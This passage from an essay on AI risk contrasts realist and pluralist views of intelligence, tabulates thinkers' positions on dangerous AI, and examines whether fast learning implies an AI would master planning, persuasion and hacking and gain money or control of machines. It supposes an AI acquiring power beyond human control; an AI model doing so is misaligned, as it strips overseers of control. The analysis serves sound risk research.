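Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, who proposed measuring generality by average performance, have also tried to explain why people disagree so much about these questions. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), they describe two views. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity that science can discover and use to rank different systems. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each of which makes sense only in its own setting.

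One of their examples is the desert ant, which keeps track of how far it has walked and in which directions, then heads straight home. This works well in a desert without landmarks but would work badly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem of finding a route in different ways. A pluralist would say that only an outside observer sees it as the same problem. But Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every successful way of living counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

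They say realists tend to fear superintelligence, while pluralists worry more about present harms such as biased software in courts. They accept that many people fall somewhere in between, as the positions in this debate show.

| Position | One underlying capacity? | Could AI become dangerously powerful? |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence is one mechanism | Yes | Yes, perhaps suddenly |
| Bostrom | Not necessarily, since skills may differ but lead to one another | Yes |
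| Alexander | No, a bundle of correlated abilities | An intelligence explosion is at least a coherent idea |
| Drexler | No, a pool of resources | Yes, but people can organise AI in safer ways |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No, and power matters more | Yes, but people can limit its power |

Only the first position in the table is clearly realist, so knowing whether someone thinks intelligence is one thing tells you little about how much they fear superintelligence. Someone could reject every ranking of minds and still worry about a system that is very good at hacking and AI research. A realist could expect laws and rival systems to keep any one AI in check.

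### Which steps survive

If cognitive ability, instrumental rationality and domain skill are separate in machines, we can predict little from a high score on mental tests about whether a system will gain power. We would have to test its planning, persuasion and hacking separately. Such a system could still be dangerous, because developers can train it directly in each of these skills. A system that can break into computers, for instance, can be dangerous even if it is bad at other tasks.

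If one system could learn any skill quickly, it would be much more reasonable to infer from its pursuit of goals that it would master strategy, persuasion and hacking. How quickly it learned would still depend on feedback. A system can try thousands of attacks on a copy of a computer network in a day and see at once which ones work, but it can't test a ten-year strategy in a day unless it has a very good simulation. It would also need access to practice material. Drexler's separation of learning from use could slow the system down by limiting that access, as long as developers kept to it.

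Fast learning wouldn't guarantee the other two steps. A system could learn any skill its developers chose without having goals of its own, although it would be easier to train as an agent. It also wouldn't automatically have money, legal authority or control of machines, although it might learn how to get them. If many companies had equally fast learners, each system would face others as capable as itself.

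How these premises are related affects how likely the whole argument is to be right. Suppose someone thinks each of the three extra premises has a 70% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

If the three claims are either all true or all false, the chance that all three are true is 70%. A critic who multiplies the three numbers is assuming that learning to plan, learning to persuade and gaining power are largely independent, while someone who uses 70% for the whole argument is assuming that a single fact about the system determines all three.
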